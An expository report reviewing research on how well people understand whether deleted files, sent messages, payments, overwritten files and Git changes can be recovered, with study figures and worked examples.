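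Many people avoid the problem by keeping their old devices. In the same survey, 73% had kept at least one, often because they worried about their data leaking. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, got similar results when it polled 2,170 members of the British public (Slashdot, *One Third of Adults Can't Delete Device Data*). Three-quarters had kept old devices, and 29% did not know how to delete their personal information from one (TechRadar, *Millions of us say we don't know how to remove data*).

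The surveys concern what a stranger might recover, not what owners think they could get back themselves. The widespread use of weak erasure methods therefore doesn't show that people underestimate how much they can recover.

### Do people delete as if it were final?

People's habits are another, indirect clue. If people generally thought deletion was easy to reverse, they might delete freely. Englefield and Beale (2025), in *Deletion Considered Harmful*, studied how 51 regular computer users managed their files, emails and other material. On a scale from 0 (keeping everything) to 1 (always deleting what no longer has potential value), the median score was 0.25. The median score for filing things in named categories was 0.875.

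Fear of irreversible loss could explain some of this reluctance. The reasons given in earlier research that Englefield and Beale review include the risk of losing something valuable, as well as the effort of deciding what to delete, sentimental attachment and cheap storage. A trash folder that keeps files for 30 days does little to help someone who fears needing a document in two years. The finding is therefore as consistent with an accurate understanding of the trash as with a belief that deletion is permanent.

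The 2022 study by Ramokapane and colleagues shows more directly that people want to be able to recover files, especially shared ones. Working in groups of five, the 20 participants sorted kinds of data, from passport copies to joke videos, by how they wanted a cloud service to delete them. The options ranged from instant, complete deletion to hiding a file so that its owner could always restore it.

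The groups often disagreed about files in their own accounts, but for a shared family folder they mostly preferred not to delete, or to delete in a way that allowed recovery. Some participants worried that relatives with little technical skill would delete things by mistake, and one expected a brother to delete every childhood photo he disliked. The more people shared a folder, the more participants wanted to be able to recover deleted files. One suggested deleting a file from a large group's folder and restoring it if anybody complained.

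That plan works only if somebody complains before the recovery window closes and the person who deleted the file can restore it. The exercise measured which kind of deletion participants wanted after researchers had described the options, but not whether they could tell which kind their own service offered. One participant recalled that people at work had recently deleted everything in a shared folder and that the team was "lucky" to recover it, which suggests that nobody had been sure beforehand that they could.

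Participants also weighed recovery against storage space. Several preferred complete deletion if files in the trash counted towards their storage limit, because moving files there would free no space. One had not known that deleted files could count, and wondered whether that was why she had kept buying more storage. Users could also wrongly assume that deleted files count. On ownCloud they don't, so someone who empties the trash to make room loses the chance to recover those files without gaining any space.

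## Do people know when a sent message can be taken back?

A sent message exists in at least two copies, and the sender usually controls only one. Email and chat programs offer ways to take a message back, with names such as Undo, Unsend, Recall and Delete. These names cover four mechanisms, which differ in how long they are available and what they leave with the recipient.

| Mechanism | Example | Time limit | What the recipient may still have |
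|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before sending | "Undo Send" in Gmail | 5 to 30 seconds | Nothing |
| Recall within an organisation | Outlook at work | One year, unless an administrator changes it | A memory of the message, or a copy they forwarded |
| Deletion from the sender's copy | "Remove for You" in Facebook Messenger | None | The whole message |
| Deletion from everyone's copy | "Undo Send" in Apple's Messages; "Delete for Everyone" in WhatsApp | 2 minutes in Messages; two days in WhatsApp | A memory of the message, a screenshot, a saved photo or a quotation in a reply |

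Gmail and Apple use the same name for different mechanisms. Gmail stops a message before it leaves, while Apple removes one that has already arrived.

### Before and after delivery

When a Gmail user presses Send, Gmail holds the message for a few seconds. If the user clicks Undo in that time, the message becomes a draft again and the recipient never gets it, so this is exact restoration. Users can set the delay to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. Outlook.com, Microsoft's personal email service, has an optional delay of up to 30 seconds. Microsoft tells users that they can't recall a message after that.

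Gmail's wording suggests that Undo Send does more than delay a message. Gmail displays "Message sent" while it is still holding the message. *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (Levine, 2023), on Google's blog, presents the feature as a way to "recall" emails. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* uses the same verb in its title, although it warns users that they cannot recall an email after the delay. In Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?*, a reader asks how Gmail can undo sending if an email is out of the sender's control once it has gone. The reader understood email correctly, but the feature's name seems to have made them doubt it. One question doesn't show how common this confusion is, but people who take the name literally may look for the Undo button after the delay has ended.

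Recall works after delivery because an organisation's mailboxes are all on the same service, which for many employers is Microsoft's Exchange Online. When a sender recalls a message, the service deletes it from each recipient's mailbox, and it then disappears from the recipient's phone and computer. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, this also works on copies that a recipient's mailbox forwarded automatically to another one in the organisation, but not on copies that the recipient forwarded by hand or with an inbox rule. If the organisation has to preserve a mailbox for a lawsuit, the recalled message still turns up in legal searches.

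Deleting only the sender's copy does not unsend a message. The recipient can still read, quote and forward it, and the sender no longer has a record of what it said.

Deletion from everyone's copy is closer to what a regretful sender wants, but it may not work on every phone. Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone* warns that a contact with older software may still see the message. In GroupMe, a group chat app, the owner of a group decides whether authors can delete their messages at all, according to Microsoft's *How do I delete messages in GroupMe?*

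WhatsApp users have up to two days to delete a message for everyone, according to the British consumer organisation Which?, and the recipient then sees a note that the message was deleted. The security company Bitdefender points out that this doesn't erase screenshots, downloaded photos, notification previews or existing backups. The Next Web reported that in an earlier version, deleting a photo for everyone also removed it from the gallery of an Android phone, but not from an iPhone set to save incoming pictures. An Android user who had seen the photo vanish from their own gallery could easily have assumed that the same happened on every phone. When the feature was new, WhatsApp said it would not tell senders if a deletion failed, according to The Independent's *WhatsApp Delete for Everyone will not always actually unsend your messages*.

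### Has it gone from the other phone?

One experiment, *User Perception and Expectations on Deleting Instant Messages* (2018), has directly tested whether people know what deleting a message does. Schnitzler, Utz and colleagues collected usable answers from 125 visitors to the main cafeteria of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany over three days in February 2018. They randomly assigned each visitor to WhatsApp, Skype or Facebook Messenger.

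Each participant sent a message from one of the researchers' phones, saw it arrive on a second phone, and then deleted it from the first. Before looking at the second phone again, they answered a question about where the message had been deleted. The researchers then showed them the second phone and asked whether the result matched their expectations.

At the time, deleting a message in Skype removed it from both phones, while deleting it in Messenger removed only the sender's copy. WhatsApp asked users to choose between "Delete for me" and "Delete for everyone", and 36 of the 39 people in that group chose to delete for everyone.

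| App | Predicted correctly before seeing the result | Said afterwards that the result matched their expectations |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 34 of 39 (87%) | 31 of 39 (80%) |
| Facebook Messenger | 38 of 45 (84%) | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| Skype | 9 of 38 (24%) | 20 of 41 (49%) |

The paper's main finding is that 80% of the WhatsApp group judged correctly on the question asked afterwards, compared with 49% of the Skype group. A chi-square test, which checks whether groups differ by more than chance would usually explain, showed a significant difference among the three apps (χ² = 9.15, 2 degrees of freedom, p = 0.010). When the researchers compared the apps in pairs, correcting for multiple comparisons, only Skype and WhatsApp differed significantly (p = 0.026). For Skype and Messenger, p was 0.17.

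People's predictions are a better measure of what they knew than whether they said the result matched their expectations. Someone could correctly predict where the message would disappear and still call the result unexpected. The researchers could classify 31 people's reasons for a mismatch, and ten of those people mentioned the notice that a message had been deleted, or the lack of one. Conversely, at least eight people in the Skype group made a prediction the researchers counted as wrong, then said the result matched their expectations. Perhaps seeing the result made them feel they had known it already. Judged by their predictions, Skype users did much worse than the 49% suggests.

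The WhatsApp score, however, is too high. The researchers accepted both "my phone only" and "both phones" as correct because WhatsApp offers both options. But eight people said the message had been deleted only from the sender's phone, and just three had chosen "Delete for me". So at least five of the eight were wrong about the option they had just picked, and at most 29 of the 39 people (74%) predicted correctly, which is still about three times the rate for Skype.

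### One button, opposite errors

Skype and Messenger users made opposite errors. In the Skype group, 26 of 38 people thought they had deleted only their own copy, so they underestimated how much they could take back. In the Messenger group, all seven people who were wrong thought the message had been deleted from both phones. Overestimating reversibility in this way is usually worse for someone who has sent a secret to the wrong person, because they may stop worrying while the recipient can still read it.

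Underestimating what deletion does can also cause harm. Nine of the participants who explained why they delete messages said they do it to free storage space. Someone who did this on Skype would also have removed the messages from their friends' phones.

Most people in both groups answered that the message had been deleted only from the sender's phone. A button marked "Delete" doesn't show whose copy it affects, so people had to guess. Because their usual guess was right for Messenger but wrong for Skype, the high score for Messenger is weak evidence that people knew how Messenger worked.

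Some participants explained where their expectations came from. One expected Messenger to delete both copies of a message because Telegram did. Another thought that only WhatsApp could delete a message from someone else's phone. A third believed that nobody could delete a message once the recipient had read it. Each rule was reasonable to learn from one app but led to a wrong prediction about another.

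Wishful thinking doesn't explain the errors in the Skype group, because most Skype participants expected deletion to do less than people generally wanted. Of all 125 participants, 54 wanted deletion to remove both copies, 51 wanted to choose each time, and only 12 wanted it to remove just their own.

The researchers credit WhatsApp's better result to the explicit choice on its screen. Familiarity may also have helped, since 34 of the 39 people in the WhatsApp group already used WhatsApp, while only 12 of the 41 in the Skype group used Skype. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but giving people the same unfamiliar app with two different deletion screens could.

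The sample is another reason for caution. Nine in ten participants were under 35, and more than 60% rated their skill with mobile devices at 4 or 5 out of 5. Older or less confident users might do worse, or might guess differently. The participants also deleted their messages almost at once, and many may have typed nothing more sensitive than "hello", which the researchers suggested to anyone unsure what to write. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people know the time limits, or whether they think about screenshots and backups when a message matters to them. At least one participant did see a problem, objecting that deletion for everyone "creates an illusion of deletability that cannot be satisfied".

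All three apps have changed since the experiment. Facebook began letting users remove messages for everyone in February 2019, at first only within 10 minutes of sending (*New Messenger Feature Gives You Ability to Remove Messages for Everyone*, 2019). Microsoft has closed Skype. WhatsApp had introduced deletion for everyone only four months before the experiment, and has extended its original seven-minute limit several times. People who have got used to deleting messages from other phones may now expect every app to allow it. If so, the typical mistake today could be overestimating what deletion does, and the 2018 percentages would be a poor guide to current users. The explanation for the errors should still hold wherever a button doesn't show whose copy it deletes.

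### What the deletion itself reveals

When a message is successfully deleted, WhatsApp and Apple's Messages put a note in its place. In the Bochum study, 79 of the 125 participants did not want the recipient to see such a note, and one said that it "sparks mistrust".

A later survey suggests they had reason to worry. In *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy Experiences, Expectations, and Measures*, Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020) asked 191 people in Europe and the United States about deleting social media posts. Just over half thought that deleting a post indicates it was sensitive, damaging or embarrassing to its owner. Fifty-four knew that someone had noticed one of their deletions, and nine said this had caused discomfort.

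The survey was about posts, which may have a large audience, and readers of a private chat may draw different conclusions. Many people delete messages only to correct a spelling mistake, the kind of reason the Bochum participants gave most often. But a recipient who sees only the note that a message was deleted can't tell whether it contained a misspelt word or an insult, so deleting a harmless message may draw more attention to it than leaving it alone.

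### Does email recall work, and do senders know?

In 2019, Microsoft reported that people using Exchange Online tried to recall messages 800,000 times a day and succeeded 40% of the time, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023). The old version of recall relied on the recipient having Outlook for Windows open, and it could remove only unread messages in the inbox.

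Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) introduced the current version, which deletes messages from the mailbox itself. Microsoft said that over 90% of recalls succeeded and that its own employees had been using this version for several months. A member of Microsoft's recall team later told customers that 98% of the "millions" of recalls each day were successful.

A successful recall means only that the service deleted the message from the mailbox. The new version can do this after the recipient has read it, so part of the improvement comes from counting cases the old version could not attempt. None of the figures measures how often recall removes a message before anyone has seen it, which a sender who emailed the wrong salary list needs to know. But for someone who attached an old draft, removing the file after the recipient has glanced at it may be good enough.

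It is harder to tell whether senders know this. The 2019 figures imply about 480,000 failed recall attempts a day, but that doesn't show that people overestimated recall, because trying takes only a few clicks and a desperate sender may try without expecting it to work. Learning what senders believed would have required asking them for a prediction first, as the researchers in Bochum did.

Microsoft gives conflicting information about whether senders can recall an email after the recipient has opened it. On its help page for ordinary users, Microsoft says they can't. In its documentation for administrators, it says that recall also removes opened messages unless an administrator has turned this off, and that the contrary statement in Outlook's recall window "is no longer accurate". A Microsoft team member who replied to customers confirmed the mistake, and explained that correcting it in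 the older version of Outlook "didn't meet the bar" for an update. Senders who believe the recall window may give up when they learn that a colleague has opened the email, and miss the chance to remove it before the colleague forwards it.

Senders can also misjudge whether a recall worked. One IT support worker tested the new version on a colleague and watched the message disappear from the colleague's inbox, but the recall report listed the attempt as a failure. Recipients may not know about a recall at all, because by default they aren't notified. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) describes an option for administrators to turn on notifications, which Microsoft added after silent deletions confused some people who remembered reading a message. The same update introduced a default limit of 365 days for recalling a message. Administrators can set the limit to anything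 from five minutes to ten years, so even with the same version of Outlook, how long a sender has may depend on where they work.

In August 2026 Microsoft began to let staff at one organisation recall messages from another's mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026), this is off by default and works only if the receiving organisation has added the sender's organisation to its list of trusted organisations. Someone about to email a supplier, or to approve an email drafted by an agent, can't tell from the address whether the supplier has done so.

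## Do people know when a payment can be reversed?

Suppose someone pays an online seller $200 for a bicycle that never arrives. If the buyer used a credit card, the card company can usually return the money. If they used a payment app or an instant bank transfer, they may get it back only if the seller agrees to return it. If they paid in cryptocurrency, only the seller can send the money back. In each case the buyer may have done little more than tap a button marked "Pay" or "Send".

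### Four ways to get money back

People may call any of these a refund, but they work differently:

| Procedure | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | The buyer or seller, before the payment is complete | The seller never collects the money |
| Merchant refund | The seller | The seller pays the buyer back |
| Chargeback | The buyer's card company, under the card network's rules | The card company takes the money back through the seller's bank |
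| Reimbursement after fraud | The buyer's bank or card company, often because the law requires it | The bank pays the buyer, even if it can't recover the money from the thief |

Only cancellation comes close to restoration. A shop often reserves money on a card when the customer orders and collects it later, so it can release the money if the customer cancels in between. The other three procedures are compensation, because a second payment offsets the first. The buyer may go without the money for weeks, and a seller who loses a chargeback may also owe a fee. After a fraud, the bank may reimburse the victim while the thief keeps the original $200, so the victim's balance is correct but someone else has taken the loss.

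### By credit card

In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 lets cardholders dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. They normally have 60 days from the first statement showing the charge, and card networks' rules often allow longer. If a thief uses the card, the cardholder generally loses no more than $50, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

A cardholder who disputes a charge may still lose, because the seller can respond with evidence, such as proof of delivery. Visa updated one of its services in April 2026 so that merchants can give banks more evidence about suspicious transactions. It is also testing a system that helps merchants settle complaints before they become formal disputes.

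The buyer also needs a valid reason for the dispute, which may be a problem when an AI agent does the shopping. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) report in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* that Visa released a framework in April 2026 for purchases that software makes according to preset criteria. According to TinyFish, an AI agent company, the rules require these purchases to follow the cardholder's criteria and require someone to keep the order confirmation and cancellation policy for at least 120 days. TinyFish also says Visa has no dispute category for a product that arrives as described but isn't what the buyer would have chosen. The buyer would then depend on the seller's return policy, which is worth checking before approving even a small purchase proposed by an agent.

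### By payment app or instant transfer

An instant transfer leaves little time to cancel. On Zelle, a payment service run by US banks, the sender can cancel only if the recipient hasn't yet enrolled.

After that, the sender's rights under US law depend on who made the transfer. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, protects customers against unauthorised transfers, which it defines as those that someone other than the customer starts without authority and that bring the customer no benefit (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator, confirmed in an answer dated December 2021 that this includes payment-app transfers by a thief who stole the customer's login details or tricked the customer into revealing them. A bank also cannot make customers bear more of the loss because they were careless, according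 to the National Law Review's summary of CFPB guidance from June 2021. Customers generally have 60 days after the bank sends the statement to report the transfer.

This can lead to opposite results for two people who fall for almost the same trick. If a caller persuades someone to read out a security code and uses it to send $200, the transfer is unauthorised and the bank generally has to refund the money. If the caller persuades them to send the $200 themselves, the transfer is authorised and Regulation E doesn't require the bank to return it. The same is true for the person who paid for the missing bicycle. Some apps protect payments that the sender marks as purchases, but their operators typically don't return money sent to the wrong person or to a scammer, according to Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation.

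In the UK, the bank would usually have to reimburse the second person too. UK rules cover authorised push payments, which are transfers that customers themselves instruct their bank to make. Most of these go through a system called Faster Payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025). Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse scam victims up to £85,000 per claim. Where the rules apply, that limit covers 99.8% of Faster Payments scams in full, and 90% by value, according to the regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024). The regulator says banks may deduct up to £100 from each claim, so a person who lost £200 might get only half of it back.

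Victims must usually claim within 13 months, and banks can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, according to Financial Compass UK's *How much will I get back from an authorised push payment (APP)*. The rules apply only to scams, so they would help the buyer if the seller never had a bicycle, but not if a genuine seller delivered a bad one or the buyer mistyped the account number.

### By cryptocurrency

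A cryptocurrency payment takes effect when a network of computers adds it to a shared record. Until then, the sender can sometimes replace it with another transaction that pays a higher fee. After that, no bank or card company can reverse it. Anyone may be able to trace the coins, but the sender can't make the recipient return them.

Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* shows how often people get their money back after a scam. The research organisation NORC surveyed 4,682 US adults for the report in March and April 2026. About 17% had lost money to a scam or cyberattack, at least temporarily.

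| How they paid in the most recent scam | Recovered their money |
|---|---|
| Credit card | 61% |
| Debit card | 45% |
| Bank transfer | 37% |
| Cash | 32% |
| Payment app | 15% |
| Cryptocurrency | 5% |

The order of the payment methods broadly fits the rules, although people may encounter different scams depending on how they pay. The percentages for each method are less certain than the size of the survey suggests, because only about 800 people had been victims. This small number may be why people who paid in cash seem to have done better than those who used an app. Even among victims who paid by credit card, about four in ten did not recover their money, so people can overestimate the protection a card gives them too.

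### What people expect from payment apps

In November 2019, NORC surveyed 2,842 US adults for AARP and included a quiz question on whether people could reclaim their money if they made an error when sending it through a payment app. AARP counted "no" as the correct answer, and 52% got it wrong.

AARP reported that about half of people (52%) "believe they are able to reclaim money sent in error". This may be too strong if some of them had said they weren't sure. Consumer Reports went further and took the result to mean that people expected the kind of fraud protection they were used to. But the question was about mistakes rather than fraud, and someone might expect to get a mistaken payment back because they had sent it to a friend.

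In *How Much Do You Know About Holiday-Related Scams in 2025?* (2025), AARP asked a question closer to Consumer Reports' interpretation. It surveyed 1,849 US adults who regularly use the internet and shop for the holidays. One of the ten true-or-false statements was that payment apps such as Cash App, Zelle and Venmo "have the same consumer protections as your credit card". Only 35% correctly marked it false.

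Some of the other 65% may have been unsure rather than mistaken. AARP's *Holiday Shopping and Scams Survey* (2024) included a similar quiz, and at least one published figure from it combined people who gave the wrong answer with people who weren't sure. The 2025 results also suggest that many people agreed with whatever statement they saw. Between 55% and 66% correctly answered each of the four true statements, compared with 34% to 50% for each of the six false ones. If people tend to agree when they are unsure, some of those who seemed to think apps were as safe as cards had no firm opinion. Also, 55% correctly said that a credit card is the safest way to make purchases, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that apps offer the same protection.

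Both quizzes still suggest that more Americans overestimate the protection of payment apps than underestimate it. But both were designed to detect overestimates, so they could hardly have shown the opposite. Neither shows whether people expect too much protection because they have used credit cards. To test that, researchers could describe the $200 bicycle to all participants, vary only the payment method, and ask them who would return the money and why.

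Other large surveys asked about risk but not about whether people expected their money back. Consumer Reports (2023) reported on four surveys it ran in 2022, each with more than 2,000 US adults. In the October survey, 51% of people who had used payment apps agreed that they were fully informed about the potential risks, though some of them may have been mistaken. In the September survey, 66% of users said they always checked that they had the right person when paying someone for the first time, but only 39% did so when paying that person again. People who check may know that a mistake is hard to reverse, or may just want to avoid having to ask for the money back.

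The March survey asked people who had tried to fix a payment problem how it had turned out. The service had resolved it for 26%, and 21% had been unable to resolve it. Another 22% said the recipient had paid them back. Consumer Reports itself calls money sent through these apps "unrecoverable". This is a fair warning about paying a stranger, but it is too pessimistic about accidentally paying the wrong friend. A person whose friends have always returned mistaken payments could easily conclude that the app can reverse them.

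Pew Research Center surveyed 6,034 US adults in July 2022 for *Payment apps like Venmo and Cash App bring convenience* (2022). Of the people who had used PayPal, Venmo, Zelle or Cash App, 47% said a major reason was that the apps make sending money safer. They may have been comparing the apps with carrying cash or posting a cheque, so this doesn't show that they expected a refund if something went wrong. Of the same users, 13% had sent money and later realised it was a scam.

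### When people give up too soon

Some scam victims underestimate their chances of getting their money back. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which many victims didn't report the scam because they thought reporting it wouldn't help them recover their money. Those who had authorised the payment themselves and had no legal claim on their bank were often right. But a victim whose login details had been stolen might have had such a claim, and could lose it by waiting too long to tell the bank.

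People who expect their bank to reimburse every scam payment are now usually right in the UK but overestimate their protection in the US. The surveys described here covered only Americans, so they don't show whether British bank customers know about the 2024 rules. Customers who still think an authorised transfer is always final may never make a claim.

### What cryptocurrency users believe

The most relevant evidence on cryptocurrency comes from reviews of mobile wallets, the apps people use to hold and send it. In *The U in Crypto Stands for Usable* (2021), Voskobojnikov, Wiese and Mehrabi Koushki collected 45,821 reviews of the five leading wallets and analysed the 6,859 about user experience. They concluded that both new and experienced users had difficulties that could lead to irreversible losses. A later paper, *Centralized Trust in Decentralized Systems* (2025), summarises the study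 as finding that users often mistakenly believe transactions are reversible.

It is hard to tell how common this mistake is. People who have just lost money have more reason than most to write a review. Some who demand a refund may also know the payment was final and be asking out of desperation, like office workers who try to recall an email without expecting it to work.

Interview studies have found wide gaps in people's understanding of cryptocurrency, though these gaps don't specifically concern reversibility. *Of Two Minds, Multiple Addresses, and One History* (2015) found that only one of ten Bitcoin users gave an explanation that showed a deeper understanding of how Bitcoin works. But people can know that a payment is final without knowing how the network verifies it, just as they can use a chargeback without knowing how banks settle card payments.

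*From Social Engineering to Quantum Threats* (2023) used interviews, drawings and card sorting to study 29 cryptocurrency users. Their major misconceptions concerned cryptographic keys, the secret codes that control their money. These misconceptions can lead people to overestimate what they can recover. A bank can reset a forgotten password, but someone who loses the only copy of a key loses the money it controls.

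Even people who know that a transaction is final may misjudge what it will do. In interviews for *TxSum* (2025), experienced users often approved transactions they couldn't fully interpret. Some relied on simple rules, such as rejecting every "unlimited approval", which lets a program spend any amount of a particular token from the user's wallet. The user can withdraw the approval later, but this doesn't bring back tokens the program has already taken, and whoever controls the program decides when to take them.

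## Do people know when overwritten files and force-pushed code can be restored?

Saving over a file can destroy as much work as deleting it, but the old contents don't go to the trash. Suppose someone opens last quarter's budget, types in this quarter's figures and presses Save instead of Save As. The new figures replace the old ones, but the file is still in its folder, so they may not notice the loss until they need the old figures.

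Whether someone can recover overwritten budget figures depends on what other copies exist. While the spreadsheet is open, undo may bring back the old figures, and saving again puts them back in the file. A backup from the night before the overwrite still contains them. A version history keeps dated versions, so the person can open last month's and copy the figures out.

"Autosave" can mean saving a separate recovery copy in case of a crash, which leaves the file alone until the user presses Save, or writing every change straight into the file. In the second case, a person who types over the figures in a budget replaces them without pressing Save, even if they meant to abandon the changes. Many online editors also keep a version history to guard against this.

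Little evidence exists about what people expect when they overwrite something, apart from UC Irvine's untested prediction about undo. Recent experiments measuring what software can recover show that reasonable expectations can easily be wrong.

### Recovering a draft from a closed tab

Waghmare and Sufi put two short drafts into several kinds of editor on a web page and closed the tab. They then tried to recover each draft by opening the page again or by using the browser's command for reopening a closed tab. They tested Firefox, Safari and Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on.

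| Editor, and what the page had saved | Open the page again (all three browsers) | Reopen the closed tab (Chromium and Firefox) | Reopen the closed tab (Safari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Plain text box, every edit saved | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | First edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
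| Rich text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Only the text that the page had last autosaved came back, unless the browser had kept the rest. A rich text editor came back empty in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, so someone who has rescued a comment by reopening a tab in Firefox might wrongly expect to rescue a formatted post the same way. Restarting Chromium or Firefox also emptied a plain text box if the page hadn't saved its text. The Safari tests used a different method, which may partly explain why their results differed.

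### Restoring a file without erasing later work

Waghmare and Sufi also simulated an AI agent's edit to a text file, followed in some cases by a colleague's edit. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. The first replaced the whole file with a copy saved before the agent's edit. The second did the same, but only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to try to remove only the agent's changes.

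| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Restored exactly | Restored exactly | Restored exactly |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's edit | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erased the colleague's edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

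Each combination gave the same result with all four versions of the file, which differed only in their characters and line endings. In a fourth scenario, no saved copy was available, and the system withheld the agent's edit. The 48 observations amount to only about a dozen distinct tests. Waghmare and Sufi chose these to probe particular weaknesses, so they don't show how often people lose work this way. The results show that restoring a whole saved copy erases any edit made since, and that the safer methods may leave the mistake in place for a person to fix.

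The restore button in a version history often works like the first method. Many services keep the version being replaced, so the colleague could still retrieve the lost paragraph if somebody noticed it was missing.

Similar things happened in the SQLite database. After an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but also removed the new row. In another test, the agent changed a value, and `ROLLBACK`, the standard database command for reversing unfinished changes, did nothing because the tool had already made the change final. Writing back a saved copy of the old value worked. When someone had since changed the same row, a safeguard prevented the old value from overwriting the newer one.

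### How Git keeps old work

Git gives programmers a far more detailed history than most office software does, but it covers only what they commit. A commit is a snapshot of the project's files with a link to the commit before it. A branch is a name that points to the latest commit in a line of work and moves forward with each new one. Each programmer normally works in a clone, a full copy of the project and its history on their own computer. They push commits to a shared copy on a server and fetch their colleagues' commits from it.

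A Git commit never changes. The programming blog The Universe of Discourse (2022) explains that Git's command for "amending" a commit actually makes a new commit and moves the branch to it. The old commit remains in storage, although no branch leads to it any longer. The programmer can look for it in the reflog, Git's local record of where each branch has pointed.

Git doesn't keep such a record for everything. Before committing, programmers collect their changes in a staging area. In the Git comic *losing your work*, Evans points out that the staging area has no history of its own. Git has no record at all of edits that a programmer has neither staged nor committed.

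### A force-push that removes a colleague's commit

Suppose Priya and Tom maintain a shop's website. The shared branch on the server contains two commits, A and B, and Priya and Tom each have a clone of the repository.

1. Priya adds a contact form, commits it as C and pushes it. The server now has A–B–C.
2. Tom hasn't fetched C. He corrects a price and commits the change as D, so his clone has A–B–D.
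3. Tom tries to push. Git refuses, because his history doesn't include C and the shared branch would lose it.
4. Tom force-pushes, which turns off that check. The server now has A–B–D.

The contact form is gone from the shared branch, so new clones won't include it. But the force-push didn't change Priya's clone, which still has A–B–C. She can fetch D, merge it with C in a new commit, M, and push M normally. The shared branch will then have both the form and the corrected price. If Priya force-pushed her own branch instead, she would remove Tom's correction, much as restoring the saved file erased the colleague's paragraph.

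Priya can reverse the force-push, but Tom needs help from her or from someone else who fetched C. His clone never contained C, so his reflog doesn't list it, and clones don't share reflogs. *My guide to using the Git push command safely* describes a similar accident as a common mistake and notes that the team can take steps to recover.

Atlassian recommends a safer option, `--force-with-lease`, to avoid overwriting a colleague's work. It would have stopped Tom's push, because the branch on the server had changed since he last fetched it. According to Git's manual, plain `--force` applies to every branch in the push, so one command may overwrite several.

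### How long the commit survives

Priya might update her clone to match the server before she notices that the form is gone. Her branch would then point to D, but her reflog would still show that it had pointed to C. She could look up C there and start a new branch from it.

Git's configuration manual gives the default time limits. Reflog entries last 90 days, or 30 days if the current branch no longer leads to the commit. Once the entry has expired, Git's cleanup can delete the commit if nothing else leads to it and it is more than two weeks old. Priya should therefore count on about 30 days. C could last much longer, because the full automatic cleanup runs only after about 6,700 separately stored items have built up, by default.

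Other explanations of Git give longer periods. *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a chapter of Git's official book, says the cleanup removes items that are "a few months old", and Evans also suggests that lost commits usually last a few months. The Universe of Discourse says an amended commit stays in storage "forever". These may be fair descriptions of what often happens, but a programmer who relied on them could start looking for a lost commit too late.

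Deleting a branch also deletes its reflog, according to Wizard Zines' *the reflog*. Git keeps a separate log of every commit the programmer has had checked out, so the missing commit may still be there, though finding it takes patience. If Priya deletes her whole clone, she loses both logs.

### A hard reset that discards an afternoon's edits

Tom now spends an afternoon redesigning the home page without committing or staging anything. He then forgets about the home page and runs `git reset --hard` to discard a failed experiment in another file, which erases both sets of edits.

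Git's *Reset Demystified* explains why. The reset command can do up to three things, in this order:

1. Move the branch to a chosen commit.
2. Make the staging area match that commit.
3. Make the files on the computer match it too.

A soft reset stops after the first step and an ordinary reset after the second, so neither touches Tom's files. A hard reset carries out all three steps and replaces the files without checking for unsaved work. The chapter calls this "one of the very few cases where Git will actually destroy data". The reflog lists commits, so Tom could have found the redesign there if he had committed it before the hard reset, but he never did.

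Tom might still be able to recover his edits from his text editor's undo history if the editor is open. Anything he had staged might also be recoverable, according to CodeRefinery's *Undoing and recovering*, though he might have to ask an expert. According to Git's manual, a hard reset can also delete files that Git has never tracked if they are in the way of files it needs to write.

Some commands that destroy edits sound milder still. `git checkout` followed by a branch name switches to that branch after checking that it won't overwrite changed files, but when followed by a file name, it replaces that file without any check. When a programmer had uncommitted edits, the version of Git shown in Git's *Undoing Things* displayed this command as a hint for discarding them. The same chapter says that programmers can almost always recover committed work, but will probably never see uncommitted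 work again.

Priya can easily restore her commit as long as she has her clone, but Tom may never get his afternoon's work back. A programmer who judged these commands by their wording would probably still fear the force-push most. The difference between the two losses matters to developers who approve an agent's commands because they expect to undo any mistakes with Git.

Git's design may also encourage people to leave work unprotected. Perez De Rosso and Jackson, in *Purposes, Concepts, Misfits, and a Redesign of Git*, point out that programmers commit both to save their work and to present it to colleagues as a logical group of changes. Someone in the middle of a long task may put off committing because the changes don't yet make sense as a group. They can commit anyway and tidy up later, or copy the files elsewhere, but both take extra effort.

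### When Git's own reversal is incomplete

A soft reset is the documented way to reverse a commit. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, it exactly restored everything they measured after an ordinary commit, but it failed when the commit completed a merge, which combines two branches.

During a merge, Git keeps markers that identify the other branch's commit. In both tests, the soft reset restored the branch, the staging area and the files, but not these markers. Someone looking at the files would see nothing wrong, but if they committed again, Git would record the combined files as an ordinary commit with no link to the other branch, and they might later have to merge the same changes again. The tests don't rule out another way of restoring the markers.

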